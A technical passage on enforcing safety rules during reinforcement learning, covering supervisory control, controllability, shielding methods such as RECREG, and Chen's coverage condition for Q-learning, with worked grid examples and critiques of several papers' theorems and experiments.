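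The deadlines above count actions. When a rule counts seconds instead, a monitor can enforce it if it delays an action, but not if it requires one. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, gives an example of each. A monitor can enforce a policy that forbids logging in for three time units after a failure, because it can block logins until enough time has passed. It can't enforce a policy that requires delivery within three time units of a request, for the same reason that it can't enforce Schneider's limit on waiting times. Similarly, a robot that must recharge within ten actions can run out of battery if one of those actions takes an hour.

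## Events that the supervisor cannot block

A supervisor that can disable every action can enforce any nonempty prefix-closed language. But some events, such as a motor failing, a robot dropping what it is carrying, or a new order arriving, happen whether or not the supervisor permits them. When a rule involves these uncontrollable events, the supervisor may have to forbid otherwise harmless actions because an uncontrollable event could follow and break the rule. Sometimes it cannot enforce the rule at all.

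A Markov decision process usually represents accidents only through its transition probabilities. A move right, for example, might succeed with probability 0.9 and slip with probability 0.1. Raman and colleagues point out that this is enough for maximising reward, but not for enforcing a rule that refers to the accident. To enforce "after dropping an item, pick it up again", the automaton has to read the drop as a letter.

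### The controllability condition

Let Σᵤ be the set of uncontrollable events. A prefix-closed specification language *L* is controllable if, for every string *w* in *L* and every event *u* in Σᵤ,

$$wu \in L(G) \implies wu \in L.$$

A specification is controllable if, whenever an uncontrollable event can happen after a permitted string, the longer string is also permitted. Events that cannot happen at that point do not matter, so the same specification can be controllable in one environment and not in another.

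Ramadge and Wonham proved in 1987 that, for a nonempty prefix-closed language *L* contained in *L*(*G*), some supervisor makes the system produce exactly *L* if and only if *L* is controllable. Moor, Schmidt and Schmuck restate this theorem in *An Efficient Algorithm for the Computation of the Controllability Prefix of ∗-Languages*.

The condition is necessary because every supervisor must leave the uncontrollable events enabled. If the system can produce *w* under supervision, and the uncontrollable event *u* can happen next, it can also produce *wu*. A supervisor can therefore restrict the system to exactly *L* only if *wu* is in *L*.

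To see that it is sufficient, let the supervisor allow every action that keeps the string in *L*, together with all uncontrollable events:

$$\Pi(w) = \{\,a : wa \in L\,\} \cup \Sigma_u.$$

The induction that proved Chen's lemma still works but needs one new case. If an uncontrollable event *u* extends *w*, controllability guarantees that *wu* is in *L*.

Suppose an agent has two actions, *a* and *b*, and a fault *u* can occur only directly after *b*. A rule forbids the substring *bu*. The string *b* obeys the rule, but *u* can follow it and break the rule, so the language is not controllable. The supervisor can't disable *u*, so it has to disable *b*, which leaves the agent with strings of *a*s. A rule about how to respond to the fault, such as "no *b* after a fault", is controllable because the supervisor can disable *b* once *u* has happened.

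### The largest controllable sublanguage

The strings containing only *a*s form the largest controllable sublanguage of the rule against *bu*. They include every string that any supervisor could safely let the agent produce.

Every specification language *L* has a largest controllable prefix-closed sublanguage, which is the union of all the controllable prefix-closed languages inside *L*. This union is controllable because any string in it belongs to one of those languages, and that language already contains all the uncontrollable extensions of the string. The union is also prefix-closed, since unions preserve prefix closure. It may be empty, for instance if a forbidden fault can occur before the agent's first action, and then no supervisor can enforce the rule.

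To compute the largest controllable sublanguage, the designer adds a violation state to the specification automaton *H*, forms its product with the environment automaton *G*, and works backwards:

1. Mark as lost every pair in which *H* is in its violation state.
2. Mark as lost every pair from which an uncontrollable event leads to a lost pair, and repeat until there are no more to mark.
3. If the starting pair is lost, the result is empty. Otherwise, disable every action that leads from a remaining pair to a lost one.

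An operator can *start*, *stop* and *repair* a machine. While it is running, the machine may *fail*, an uncontrollable event. The rule allows at most one failure.

| Failures so far | Machine | Possible events | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | idle | *start* | kept |
| 0 | running | *stop*, *fail* | kept |
| 1 | broken | *repair* | kept |
| 1 | idle | *start* | kept, with *start* disabled |
| 1 | running | *stop*, *fail* | lost |

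A second failure would break the rule, and nothing can prevent one while the machine is running, so the supervisor must avoid the last pair. It lets the machine run until its first failure and allows one repair, but never lets the machine start again.

The repaired machine is now at a dead end. A designer who wants to remove dead ends too has to alternate between the two kinds of deletion, because each can make the other necessary. Deleting the pair for the repaired, idle machine leaves the broken machine with no next event, so its pair has to be deleted too. The running machine's pair is then lost, because a failure would lead to a deleted pair. The supervisor therefore has to disable *start* from the outset, which makes the idle machine a dead end as well, and no pairs remain. A designer who is content for the machine to end up idle can keep the supervisor shown in the table by marking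 the idle pairs as acceptable endings.

According to Moor and colleagues, the full computation, which also keeps a marked state reachable, takes time proportional to *n*² for a product with *n* states. They also note that the designer cannot learn from an empty result what to change. They therefore compute the controllability prefix, the set of strings from which a supervisor could still succeed if the system had already produced them. If a forbidden fault can occur only before the first move, this set contains every permitted string with at least one move, so the designer can see that only the start-up needs changing.

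Some supervisors can also force an event, such as an emergency stop, to pre-empt any other event that could happen at that moment, including a fault. Tong and Cai (2026) study such supervisors in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*. In the machine above, the supervisor could allow a restart after the repair if it forced a *stop* immediately afterwards, but the machine would then do no work.

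### Events that the supervisor cannot see

A supervisor may also miss some events because no sensor reports them. It then has to make the same decision after any two strings that look the same to it. The corresponding condition on the language is called observability. Let *s* and *s′* be two strings in *L* that look the same. For every controllable action *a*, observability requires that

$$sa \in L \ \text{ and }\ s'a \in L(G) \implies s'a \in L.$$

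Observability requires that if the supervisor cannot distinguish two strings in *L*, an action allowed after one and possible after the other must be allowed after both. Tong and Cai explain that a supervisor that produces exactly *L* exists if and only if *L* is controllable and observable.

The rule against two right moves in a row is not observable if the supervisor can't see up moves. The strings *r* and *ru* then look the same to the supervisor, but the rule allows another right move only after *ru*. To enforce the rule, the supervisor has to keep *r* disabled after a right move until it sees *d* or *l*. This also blocks strings such as *rur*, which obey the rule.

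When some events are hidden from the supervisor, there may be no largest language that it can enforce. Suppose a robot can *unlatch* a crate or *lift* it, no sensor reports the unlatching, and the rule forbids lifting after unlatching. The supervisor can disable *unlatch* permanently and allow *lift*, or do the reverse. It can't allow both, because it would then allow *lift* after an *unlatch* it had not seen. Neither option allows everything the other does, so the designer has to choose. Similarly, Tong and Cai prove that when supervisors can force events, there is in general no single least restrictive supervisor.

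### Two robots and a one-item buffer

Raman and colleagues illustrate controllability with a small factory. Robot 1 picks up items where they arrive and takes them to a buffer that holds one item. Robot 2 carries them from the buffer to a processing station. Each robot has six controllable actions: four moves, a pick-up and a drop. Robot 2 can also break down and later return to service, both uncontrollable events. Robot 1 may deliver only to an empty buffer, Robot 2 may collect only from a full one, and each robot must deliver an item within five steps of picking it up.

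Suppose Robot 1 picks up an item while the buffer is full, expecting Robot 2 to empty the buffer in the next step, but Robot 2 breaks down. Robot 1 must deliver the item within five steps but may not deliver to a full buffer. It can obey both rules only if Robot 2 is repaired in time, and the supervisor can't make that happen. Raman and colleagues conclude that the specification is not controllable, and that in its largest controllable sublanguage Robot 1 picks up an item only if the buffer is empty.

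The conclusion that the specification is uncontrollable is right for the intended deadline, but not for the formula as written. A robot satisfies that formula if it never drops its item. The written specification is therefore controllable, because a breakdown cannot violate it and the supervisor can always disable a late drop.

Their solution also leaves out Robot 2, which has the same five-step deadline and may break down while carrying an item. If its time out of service counts towards the deadline, no supervisor can guarantee the delivery. The largest controllable sublanguage would then contain no sequence in which Robot 2 picks anything up, and the factory would stop once Robot 1 had filled the buffer. The designer could avoid this by pausing the count during breakdowns.

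#### The experiment with one agent

Raman and colleagues report no simulation of the two robots. Their claim that the agent completes its task 100% of the time comes from a different task, in which a single agent collects items 1, 2 and 3 on a grid and returns to its starting point. The agent always unloads the most recently picked-up item first and has to unload them in the order 3, 2, 1, so it must pick them up in the order 1, 2, 3. When it is carrying all three, it may accidentally drop item 1. If it then picked item 1 back up, that item would come off first. A rule therefore requires it to drop items 2 and 3 immediately and then pick up all three in order. Another rule forbids two left turns or two right turns in a row.

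The rule about accidents is controllable because the accidental drop can happen only when the agent is carrying all three items, and the rule permits it then. A reward machine handles the order of the first pick-ups. The agent receives −10 per step at first, −8 once it has item 1, −6 once it also has item 2 and −1 once it has all three. If it picks them up in the wrong order, it receives −20 per step from then on.

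The agent uses Q-learning with forbidden actions masked. It keeps separate Q-values for each combination of states of the two specification automata and the reward machine, and each update takes the maximum over the actions permitted in the new combination.

The published pseudocode has two errors. It advances the automata only after the agent's own actions, although they also have to read the accidental drops. On the last step of an episode, it adds α*R* to the Q-value without subtracting α times the old value, so with repeated visits the Q-value would diverge instead of converging to *R*.

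Training lasted 500,000 episodes of at most 60 steps each, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The probability of a random choice fell from 25% to 1.9%. By the end, the agent completed the task in about 95% of episodes. With random choices switched off, it completed the task optimally every time, so the failures came from exploration.

The experiment by Raman and colleagues shows that the algorithm can learn one task under a supervisor. They did not train an agent without the supervisor, so the experiment does not show how the supervisor affected learning. They also did not simulate any specification that fails the controllability test.

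### Shielding as a game against the environment

The letters in the running rule are the agent's own commands. Many safety rules instead restrict where the agent ends up, such as a rule against entering a particular cell, so their letters describe the states that the environment reaches. A supervisor can disable the actions that might lead to a state, but it can't disable the outcome itself.

Shielding treats this problem as a two-player game. In each turn, the shield permits some actions, the agent takes one of them, and the environment responds with any outcome possible after that action. The shield wins if the outcomes never form a bad prefix. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) explains that classical shields, such as the one by Alshiekh and colleagues, need a model of the environment for this. The model covers only what matters for safety, and designers usually make it pessimistic.

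Suppose the floor of the 4-by-4 grid is slippery, so that any command may move the agent down instead, and the agent must never enter cell 10. Cell 6 is directly above cell 10, so the shield can't guarantee safety there: the agent may slip into cell 10 whatever it does. Cell 2 is unsafe too, because the agent may slip from there into cell 6. The other 13 cells, including the goal, are safe. The shield has to block right moves from cells 1, 5 and 9, left moves from cells 3, 7 and 11, and the up move from cell 14. The agent can still reach the goal by going down the left-hand column and along the bottom row.

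This is the same backward search as for the largest controllable sublanguage, with slips as the uncontrollable events. Classical shielding uses methods from reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of systems that respond to inputs, while supervisor theory comes from control engineering. Schmuck and colleagues prove that the two fields' algorithms reduce to the same computation when inputs and outputs alternate and the environment's behaviour is itself a safety property.

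Reactive synthesis and supervisory control can give different answers. In reactive synthesis, designers often require a guarantee to hold only if the environment meets some assumption, so a controller can satisfy the requirement by making the assumption false. Supervisory control rules out these solutions by requiring that the environment always remain able to do what the model assumes it will eventually do.

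#### From certainty to probability

A classical shield guarantees that the agent will never violate the specification, provided that the shield's model includes every possible outcome. But it treats a slip that happens once in a million moves the same as one that happens every other move. If any command could send the agent to cell 10, however rarely, the shield could not give this guarantee even before the first move. The designer would then have to settle for a limit on the probability of a violation.

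Suppose the agent slips with probability 0.1. In cell 6, the lowest risk of entering cell 10 is 0.1, which the agent achieves by moving left or right immediately. In cell 2, the lowest risk is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, because the agent would have to slip twice. A shield that allows actions with a risk of up to 0.05 would let the agent enter cell 2 from the side, but not cell 6. Pranger and Könighofer's shield uses its threshold in this way.

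A shield that limits the risk of each action needs the probability of each outcome, not only a list of possible outcomes. If the probabilities are unknown, the agent has to estimate them from experience, and the shield can be wrong until the estimates are good. Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't limit the risk of the whole run, because small risks add up over many steps.

### RECREG and the budget for risk

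Goodall and Belardinelli designed RECREG to limit the probability that the agent ever breaks the rule. The designer chooses this limit, η. The rule can be any regular safety property, meaning one whose bad prefixes a finite automaton can recognise. The automaton reads labels of the states the agent visits. RECREG forms the product of the automaton and the Markov decision process, so the probability of breaking the rule becomes the probability of reaching a product state in which the automaton has recognised a bad prefix.

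On this product, the agent learns a task policy to maximize reward and a backup policy to minimize the probability of a violation. The backup policy's training weights late and early violations equally, whereas ordinary discounting would give late ones less weight.

At each step *t*, the task policy proposes an action. The shield calculates the risk of a violation if the agent takes that action and follows the backup policy afterwards. If this risk is below the step's budget η*ₜ*, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it takes the backup policy's action. Recovery RL, an earlier method, also has a backup policy, but it calculates the risk assuming that the agent will continue with the combined policy. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that this makes it intervene too often.

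The budgets must add up to no more than η. For an episode of *T* steps, the designer can set each to η/*T*. For an endless run, they can shrink over time, for example according to

$$\eta_t = \frac{6\eta}{\pi^2 (t+1)^2}, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \eta_t = \eta.$$

#### An error in the safety theorem

According to the paper's first theorem, the probability of a violation is at most η if the backup policy's initial risk is below η and the budgets sum to at most η. This is false, because the proof leaves out the risk on steps where the backup policy acts.

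Take η = 5% and an episode of ten steps, with a budget of 0.5% for each. Suppose every possible first action has a 4.5% risk of an immediate violation, and from then on the backup policy always has a safe action. The first proposal exceeds its budget, so the backup policy acts and takes the 4.5% risk. On each of the other nine steps, the task policy can propose an action with a 0.49% risk, which the shield allows. The total risk is

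$$1 - 0.955 \times 0.9951^{9} \approx 0.086,$$

or 8.6% instead of at most 5%.

The designer can correct the error by subtracting the backup policy's starting risk from the sum of the budgets. When the backup policy acts, its risk stays the same on average. When the task policy acts at step *t*, that risk increases by less than the budget η*ₜ* on average. The probability of a violation is therefore at most the starting risk plus the sum of the budgets, and the subtraction keeps this total below η. If the starting risk is zero, the original theorem is correct.

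#### Dividing up the risk

Equal budgets for each step can be very restrictive. The test task Bridge Crossing has a 5% risk limit and up to 400 steps, so each step gets 0.0125%. An agent next to lava on its slippery grid has about a 1% chance of slipping in, so the shield would keep it well away. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore carry unused risk forward. After each step, they subtract only the risk of an immediate violation from the remaining budget, because subtracting each action's whole future risk would count the same danger several times.

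An alternative method, ProbShield, divides the remaining risk among the possible next states. This preserves the best policy under the overall risk limit, but the agent has to choose the division as well as the action, which makes learning harder.

#### Three levels of prior knowledge

RECREG has three modes, which differ in how the shield calculates risk.

| Mode | How the shield gets the risk | When the guarantee applies |
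|---|---|---|
| Exact | Calculates it from known transition probabilities | From the first step |
| Model-based | Estimates the transition probabilities from experience and looks ahead | With high probability, after enough visits to every state and action |
| Model-free | Learns the risk directly, with updates like those of Q-learning | In the limit of endless learning |

The guarantees in the table also hold only with the corrected budgets. The model-based and model-free modes look only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they rely on a dangerous action causing harm within that many steps. For instance, a car that can no longer brake in time will soon hit the obstacle.

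For Bridge Crossing, which has 400 cells and five actions, the formula in the proof of the model-based guarantee requires about 38 billion visits to each state-action pair under the paper's settings. The formula allows for an action leading to any cell. If it allowed for only the five cells that an action can reach, it would still require more than two billion visits to each pair. At the fastest reported speed for the model-based mode on Bridge Crossing, the agent takes about 3.6 million steps an hour across all pairs. The theorem therefore does not explain the mode's good results, though they are still evidence of how it performs.

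RECREG gives blocked actions a value of zero, which makes them unattractive only if no reward is negative. One of the test tasks, Media Streaming, breaks this condition because its only reward is a penalty of −1.

#### Measured violations and returns

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on small simulated tasks. In Media Streaming, the agent has to keep a data buffer from running empty and pays a penalty for filling it quickly. In Bridge Crossing, it must avoid lava. Colour Bomb is a slippery grid. Under one of its rules, an agent that enters a certain kind of cell must reach another kind and stay there for two steps, all within ten steps. The automaton for this rule has 22 states. In Mini Pacman, the agent collects food while avoiding a ghost. The table compares the three modes with ProbShield, which also knows the transition probabilities, and with ordinary Q-learning. Each entry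 gives the share of episodes without a violation, followed by the average return (total reward per episode).

| Task and required safety | Q-learning | Exact | Model-based | Model-free | ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming, 96% | 0%; −0.02 | 95.1%; −21.4 | 98.5%; −22.9 | 96.1%; −21.7 | 99.0%; −26.0 |
| Bridge Crossing, 95% | 36.8%; 0.30 | 100%; 1.00 | 99.8%; 1.00 | 99.8%; 1.00 | 97.8%; 0.93 |
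| Colour Bomb, ten-step rule, 99% | 0%; 32.7 | 99.7%; 26.3 | 99.6%; 23.2 | 97.9%; 26.5 | 98.5%; 19.0 |
| Mini Pacman, 99% | 39.6%; 0.99 | 99.7%; 1.00 | 98.4%; 0.06 | 89.4%; 0.91 | 99.3%; 0.97 |

The exact mode had a higher return than ProbShield on all four tasks. It met the safety requirement on three of them and missed it on Media Streaming by about one standard error.

Each of the other two modes reached the required level in only five of the nine combinations of task and rule, although Goodall and Belardinelli write in their summary that both match the constraint in almost all cases. For three of the Colour Bomb rules, the paper gives the requirement as 99% in the results but 97.5% in the description of the task. With the lower figure, the model-free mode succeeds in eight cases and the model-based mode in six.

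Mini Pacman, the largest of these tasks with 8,124 states, was the hardest for both agents. The model-free agent met the ghost in about one episode in ten. The model-based agent was much safer, but it rarely collected the food. Checking each action also slowed it from about 2,600 steps per second in the other modes to at most 250.

RECREG was not always better than methods that limit the expected cost of violations. Three of these methods earned nothing on Bridge Crossing, but on Colour World, another grid task, all three met the safety requirement with a perfect return of 1.00. RECREG's model-free mode had a return of 0.91 there, and its model-based mode 0.71.

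#### Larger tasks

Tables are impractical when the agent's input is images, so Goodall and Belardinelli also combined RECREG with DreamerV3, a learning system that builds a model of its environment. For each proposed action, the shield uses this model to simulate 512 possible futures in which the backup policy takes over after the first step. Earlier in 2026, they built a similar shield that predicts outcomes with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions.

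The DreamerV3 version was tested on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The table shows averages over five training runs.

| Method | Return | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 alone | 2,440 | 0.179% |
| DreamerV3 with a penalty for violations | 580 | 0.019% |
| An earlier shield by the same authors | 2,480 | 0.020% |
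| RECREG | 2,700 | 0.025% |

RECREG cut the violation rate by about 86% without reducing the return. Its return exceeded those of the earlier shield and of DreamerV3 alone by less than the standard errors, so the differences may be due to chance. In a simulated driving task, RECREG reduced the violation rate from 5.6% to 0.5%, but the return fell from 22.2 to 17.3.

The formal guarantee doesn't cover these larger experiments. The shield allowed a risk of 1% at every step, and a Seaquest episode can last 27,000 steps, so the allowed risks add up to far more than 100%.

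## Whether blocked actions stop the agent from learning the true action values

Q-learning finds the true value of an action in a state only if the agent keeps trying that action there. A supervisor that sometimes blocks actions does not prevent this if it still allows each action on some visits to each state. If it blocks an action on every visit to a state, that action's Q-value there never changes, and any error in it can spread to the Q-values of other states.

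The 4-by-4 grid has 15 cells besides the goal, so with four actions the agent has 60 Q-values to learn. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) proves that for a discount factor below 1, Q-values converge to their true values with probability 1 if the learning rates meet two conditions. For each state-action pair, the rates used on visits to that pair must add up to infinity, and their squares must have a finite sum. A rate of 1/*n* on the *n*th visit meets both conditions. No rate is above 1, so the first condition fails for any pair that the agent visits only a finite number of times.

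The theorem allows the agent to choose actions in any way, even based on its whole history. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) likewise notes that the agent may visit state-action pairs arbitrarily, provided it visits each infinitely often. A supervisor is therefore compatible with the theorem, because it affects which actions the agent takes but not the resulting transitions or rewards.

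### Coverage

Chen calls a supervisor optimality-preserving if the agent has a positive probability of taking every action in every non-goal state. The corresponding property of the specification language is coverage. A language *L* covers the environment automaton *G* if

$$\text{for every non-goal state } s \text{ and action } a \text{ there is a } w \in L \text{ that leads to } s, \text{ with } wa \in L.$$

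One such string is enough for each pair, even if the rule blocks *a* in *s* after every other string.

By Chen's Theorem 5.1, a supervisor enforcing *L* is optimality-preserving if and only if *L* covers *G*. The proof starts with an arbitrary non-goal state *s* and action *a*.

Suppose *L* covers *G*, and let *w* be the string that coverage provides for this pair. The supervised agent can produce exactly the strings in *L*, so the supervisor enables each action of *wa* in turn. The policy gives every enabled action a positive probability, so *wa* has a positive probability.

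Conversely, suppose the agent has a positive probability of taking *a* in *s*. Then it can produce some string *w* that leads to *s* and follow it with *a*. The supervised agent can produce both *w* and *wa*, so both are in *L*, as coverage requires.

The proof is short because the definition of "optimality-preserving" concerns only visits. The convergence theorem for Q-learning does the rest of the work.

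### Testing for coverage

A language can contain infinitely many strings, but the product of the specification automaton *H* and the environment *G* has finitely many states. For each non-goal cell, the designer lists the actions enabled in at least one reachable product state that contains the cell. According to Chen's Theorem 5.2, *L* covers *G* if every list contains all the actions, because any string leading to a product state (*h*, *s*) where *a* is enabled can serve as *w* for the pair (*s*, *a*).

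Chen states this test only as a sufficient condition, but it is also necessary:

1. If *L* covers *G*, then for any non-goal cell *s* and action *a* there is a string *w* that leads to *s*, with *w* and *wa* both in *L*.
2. The product generates *L*, so *w* takes it to some reachable state (*h*, *s*).
3. The product can also read *wa*, so *a* is enabled in (*h*, *s*) and appears in the list for *s*.

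A failed test is therefore conclusive, and the actions missing from the lists are the ones the agent will never try. For the rule against two right moves in a row, 26 reachable product states contain a non-goal cell, so the test takes 104 lookups.

### Three rules on the grid

Under the running rule, the agent can try all 60 pairs. To reach the cell *i* columns to the right of the start and *j* rows below it, the agent can use the string

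$$(ru)^i\, d^{\,j}.$$

The agent bumps into the top border on each *u* and stays in place. The string never contains *rr* or ends in *r*, so all four actions are available when the agent arrives.

Chen's second scenario allows *r* only directly after *d*. A down move never ends in the top row, so the agent can never go right from cells 0, 1, 2 or 3. It can try the other 56 state-action pairs. Strings of the form (*dru*)*ⁱdʲ* obey the rule and can reach any cell. Below the top row, these strings end in *d*, so all four actions are available. In the top row, *u*, *d* and *l* are available.

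The test for cell 1 compares the two rules.

| Rule | Last action | Actions enabled in cell 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No *rr* | Not *r* | *u*, *r*, *d*, *l* |
| No *rr* | *r* | *u*, *d*, *l* |
| *r* only directly after *d* | Not *d* | *u*, *d*, *l* |
| *r* only directly after *d* | *d* | The agent cannot be in cell 1 |

Chen's introduction mentions a stricter rule, under which the agent may go right only immediately after two up moves. The agent can then never go right in the two lower rows, because two up moves always end in one of the two upper rows. This rules out seven pairs on this grid.

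The rule also prevents the agent from trying an eighth pair, going right in cell 7 on the right-hand border, but the test misses it. The agent could go right there only if it had reached cell 7 by moving up twice from cell 15, but cell 15 is the goal, where the episode ends. Chen's environment automaton has transitions out of the goal, so the test counts this pair as one the agent can try. The definition of coverage has the same flaw because it accepts strings that pass through the goal. The designer can correct both by first deleting the goal's outgoing transitions. This does not change the results for the other two rules, because the strings above avoid the goal.

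### How an untried action affects the other values

Suppose the agent earns 10 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, γ is 0.9, and every Q-value starts at 0. When *r* is allowed only directly after *d*, the Q-values of the four untried state-action pairs stay at 0, although their true values are 5.90, 6.56, 7.29 and 7.29. The other 56 Q-values still converge to their true values because the update uses only the highest Q-value in the next cell, and in the top row going down is always at least as good as going right. The agent therefore learns to act optimally in every cell, even though the supervisor is not optimality-preserving.

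With different rewards, the same four pairs can lead the agent to a bad policy. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and the Q-values again start at 0. All the true values are now negative, so the untried pairs, still at 0, have the highest Q-values in the top row. In cell 0, the Q-value of bumping into the border converges to −1 and that of going down converges to −1.9. Once the agent stops exploring, it therefore bumps into the border forever. With coverage, the initial values make no difference in the long run.

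*State-Separated SARSA* (2024) observes that an agent needs only the values of state-action pairs that it can visit under some policy. This is true in the paper's setting because the values of states the agent never visits don't enter any update. But on the grid, the agent visits cell 0, and the maximum includes the value of the untried action each time.

The designer can avoid the problem by leaving the four untried pairs out of the maximum. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) takes the maximum over admissible actions only, to prevent "optimistic value propagation through infeasible actions".

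This remedy does not help when the untried action is the only good one. Under the rule that requires two up moves before a right move, the agent can never go right from cell 14 into the goal. With a reward of 10 at the goal and initial values of 0, the best Q-value it learns in cell 14 is 6.56, for going up twice, right once and down twice, while the true value of going right there is 10. The error also affects other state-action pairs. For example, going down from cell 10 to cell 14 gets a value of 5.90 instead of 9.

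If rewards are never negative and Q-values start at 0, the agent learns the true values of the state-action pairs it tries, as long as it can try at least one optimal action in each state. This condition is weaker than coverage, but the designer has to know the optimal actions to check it, whereas checking coverage requires only the rule and a map.

### From a positive probability to endless visits

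Coverage gives each state-action pair a positive probability of being visited in an episode, but convergence requires infinitely many visits to each pair. Chen infers infinitely many visits from this positive probability by letting the number of episodes grow without limit. This inference needs two further assumptions.

First, exploration must not fade too quickly. Suppose the agent picks a random action with probability ε = 1/√*i* in episode *i*, and its highest Q-value is for *d* in every cell above the bottom row. Without a rule, the agent needs two random choices to try *r* in cell 1, as in *rr*. Under the running rule, it needs at least three, as in *rur*. The probability of trying *r* there in episode *i* therefore falls roughly as 1/*i* without the rule and as 1/*i*^1.5 with it. Summed over all episodes, these probabilities are infinite without the rule, so the agent tries *r* there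 infinitely often, but finite with the rule, so it eventually stops. Keeping ε above a positive minimum avoids this problem.

Second, every episode must end. A limit of four right moves per episode satisfies coverage, because reaching any column takes at most three right moves and leaves at least one to try there. But the agent can use up all four by alternating right and left. It is then stuck in the left-hand column, where it can move for ever without reaching the goal. Each episode carries some risk of this, so with probability 1 some episode never ends, and the agent never goes right again.

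A time limit solves this if it leaves enough steps to reach every state-action pair. When the limit ends an episode short of the goal, the last update must still use the Q-values of the cell where the agent stopped. If the program treats that cell as a goal with no future reward, it stores a wrong value in the Q-table.

### What "optimality preservation" preserves

The name suggests that the agent can still behave optimally while it obeys the rule. Coverage neither guarantees this nor is necessary for it.

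| Rule | Pairs never tried | Moves in the shortest permitted route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 |
| No *rr* | 0 | 6 |
| The first action must be *u* | 0 | 7 |
| *r* only directly after *d* | 4 | 6 |
| *r* only directly after *uu* | 8 | 12 |

Coverage fails when *r* is allowed only directly after *d*, even though the constraint permits *drdrdr*, a shortest route at six moves. If the first action must be *u*, the agent bumps into the border and may then do anything, so coverage holds, but the wasted first move makes a six-move route impossible.

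The loss can be much larger. If the first 100 actions must all be *u*, coverage still holds, and the agent still learns a value of 5.90 for the best action in cell 0. But with a reward of 10 at the goal, it can earn at most 10 × 0.9¹⁰⁵, or about 0.00016, from the start under the rule.

Coverage preserves the agent's ability to learn the unconstrained optimum, which is Chen's stated aim. The Q-values it learns do not reflect the rule, so an agent that follows them without a supervisor may break it. In the running example, *r* and *d* have equal Q-values in every cell above the bottom row and left of the last column. An agent that always chooses *r* in a tie takes the route *rrrddd*, and one that always chooses *d* takes *dddrrr*. Both routes break the rule. An agent that chooses at random in ties obeys the rule in only one episode in eight.

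Keeping the supervisor prevents the violations but does not ensure a short route. An agent that breaks ties in favor of *d* goes down to cell 12 and then has to bump into the bottom border between right moves. Its route, *dddrdrdr*, takes eight moves, although the rule permits a route of six. To find the shorter route reliably, the agent has to learn values that take the rule into account.

Coverage is most useful for a temporary rule, because the unconstrained values are the wrong target if the rule is permanent. If engineers will repair the robot's motor after training, the robot can obey the rule while it learns and use the unconstrained values after the repair. Chen also suggests a teacher who knows the environment and restricts a student's actions during learning. The teacher can check in advance whether the restrictions will keep the student from finding the unconstrained optimum.

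### Which updates learn the unconstrained values

The update has to take its maximum over all the actions in the next state, including any that the supervisor has just disabled. Chen's conclusion that the designer can choose the update rule and the supervisor independently is therefore too broad.

Suppose the agent goes right from cell 12 to cell 13. Under the running rule, it may not go right again immediately, although that would be the best move without the rule. If the update takes the maximum over all actions, including the disabled one, the Q-value of going right from cell 12 converges to 8.1. This is the correct value without the rule, when the agent can make three right moves in a row to reach the goal and its reward of 10. If the update leaves the disabled action out of the maximum, the Q-value converges to 6.56, the correct value under the rule, because the agent has to insert another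 action after each of the first two right moves. A programmer who wants the unconstrained values can therefore mask disabled actions when the agent chooses an action, but must not mask them in the update.

SARSA, another common algorithm, replaces the maximum with the Q-value of the action *a′* that the agent actually takes next:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,R + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

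SARSA is called an on-policy method because it learns the value of the policy that the agent follows, including its exploration. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates how this differs from Q-learning with an agent that walks near a cliff. Q-learning learns the shortest path, along the edge, while SARSA learns a path further away because a random step near the edge can make the agent fall.

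Without a supervisor, SARSA can find the optimal values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and its policy becomes greedy in the limit, meaning that it always takes the action with the highest Q-value. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* reports this result, which Singh and colleagues proved in 1998.

A supervisor can make the second part impossible. Under the true unconstrained values, the greedy action in cell 13 is *r*, but directly after a right move the probability of *r* is zero, however little the agent explores. The next action in the SARSA update for going right from cell 12 is therefore never *r*, so the Q-value of that move cannot approach 8.1 and instead approaches 6.56 as exploration fades. Coverage holds throughout, so it is not enough on its own for SARSA to learn the true values.

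A variant called Virtual Sarsa avoids this. Its update uses a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, before any modification. If that policy would choose *r* in cell 13, the update uses the Q-value of *r* there, even though the supervisor makes the agent do something else. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) proves that Virtual Sarsa converges to the values of the unmodified task if the agent's policy becomes greedy and the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. The proof covers modifications that depend on the policy and the current state, so it would need to be extended to cover a supervisor that depends on the action string.

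### When the environment is random or unknown

Chen's test assumes a known, deterministic environment and a policy that always complies with the supervisor. Chen suggests that theories of stochastic automata and probabilistic languages might relax the first assumption. For a finite environment, the designer can do this more simply by including in the product every transition with positive probability and then listing the enabled actions as before. The exact probabilities affect how often the agent visits each pair, but not coverage.

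Randomness can even let the robot try state-action pairs that the rule would otherwise put out of reach. Suppose a down command sometimes leaves the robot where it is, and the rule allows *r* only directly after *d*. A robot in cell 0 can then issue *d*, fail to move and go right. It can do the same in the other three cells of the top row, so it can try all 60 pairs.

The supervisor still works if the designer has no map, but the designer cannot run the test before training. The designer can instead count the agent's visits to each pair during training. Once every count is above zero, the agent's action strings have reached every pair. A count of zero does not prove that a pair is unreachable, because the agent may not have found the right string yet.

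Chen offers proofs and illustrations but no training runs, and no later paper appears to have tested or extended the coverage theorem. An experiment with 60 Q-values would take little compute and could measure how much a rule slows learning, which the theorem does not address.

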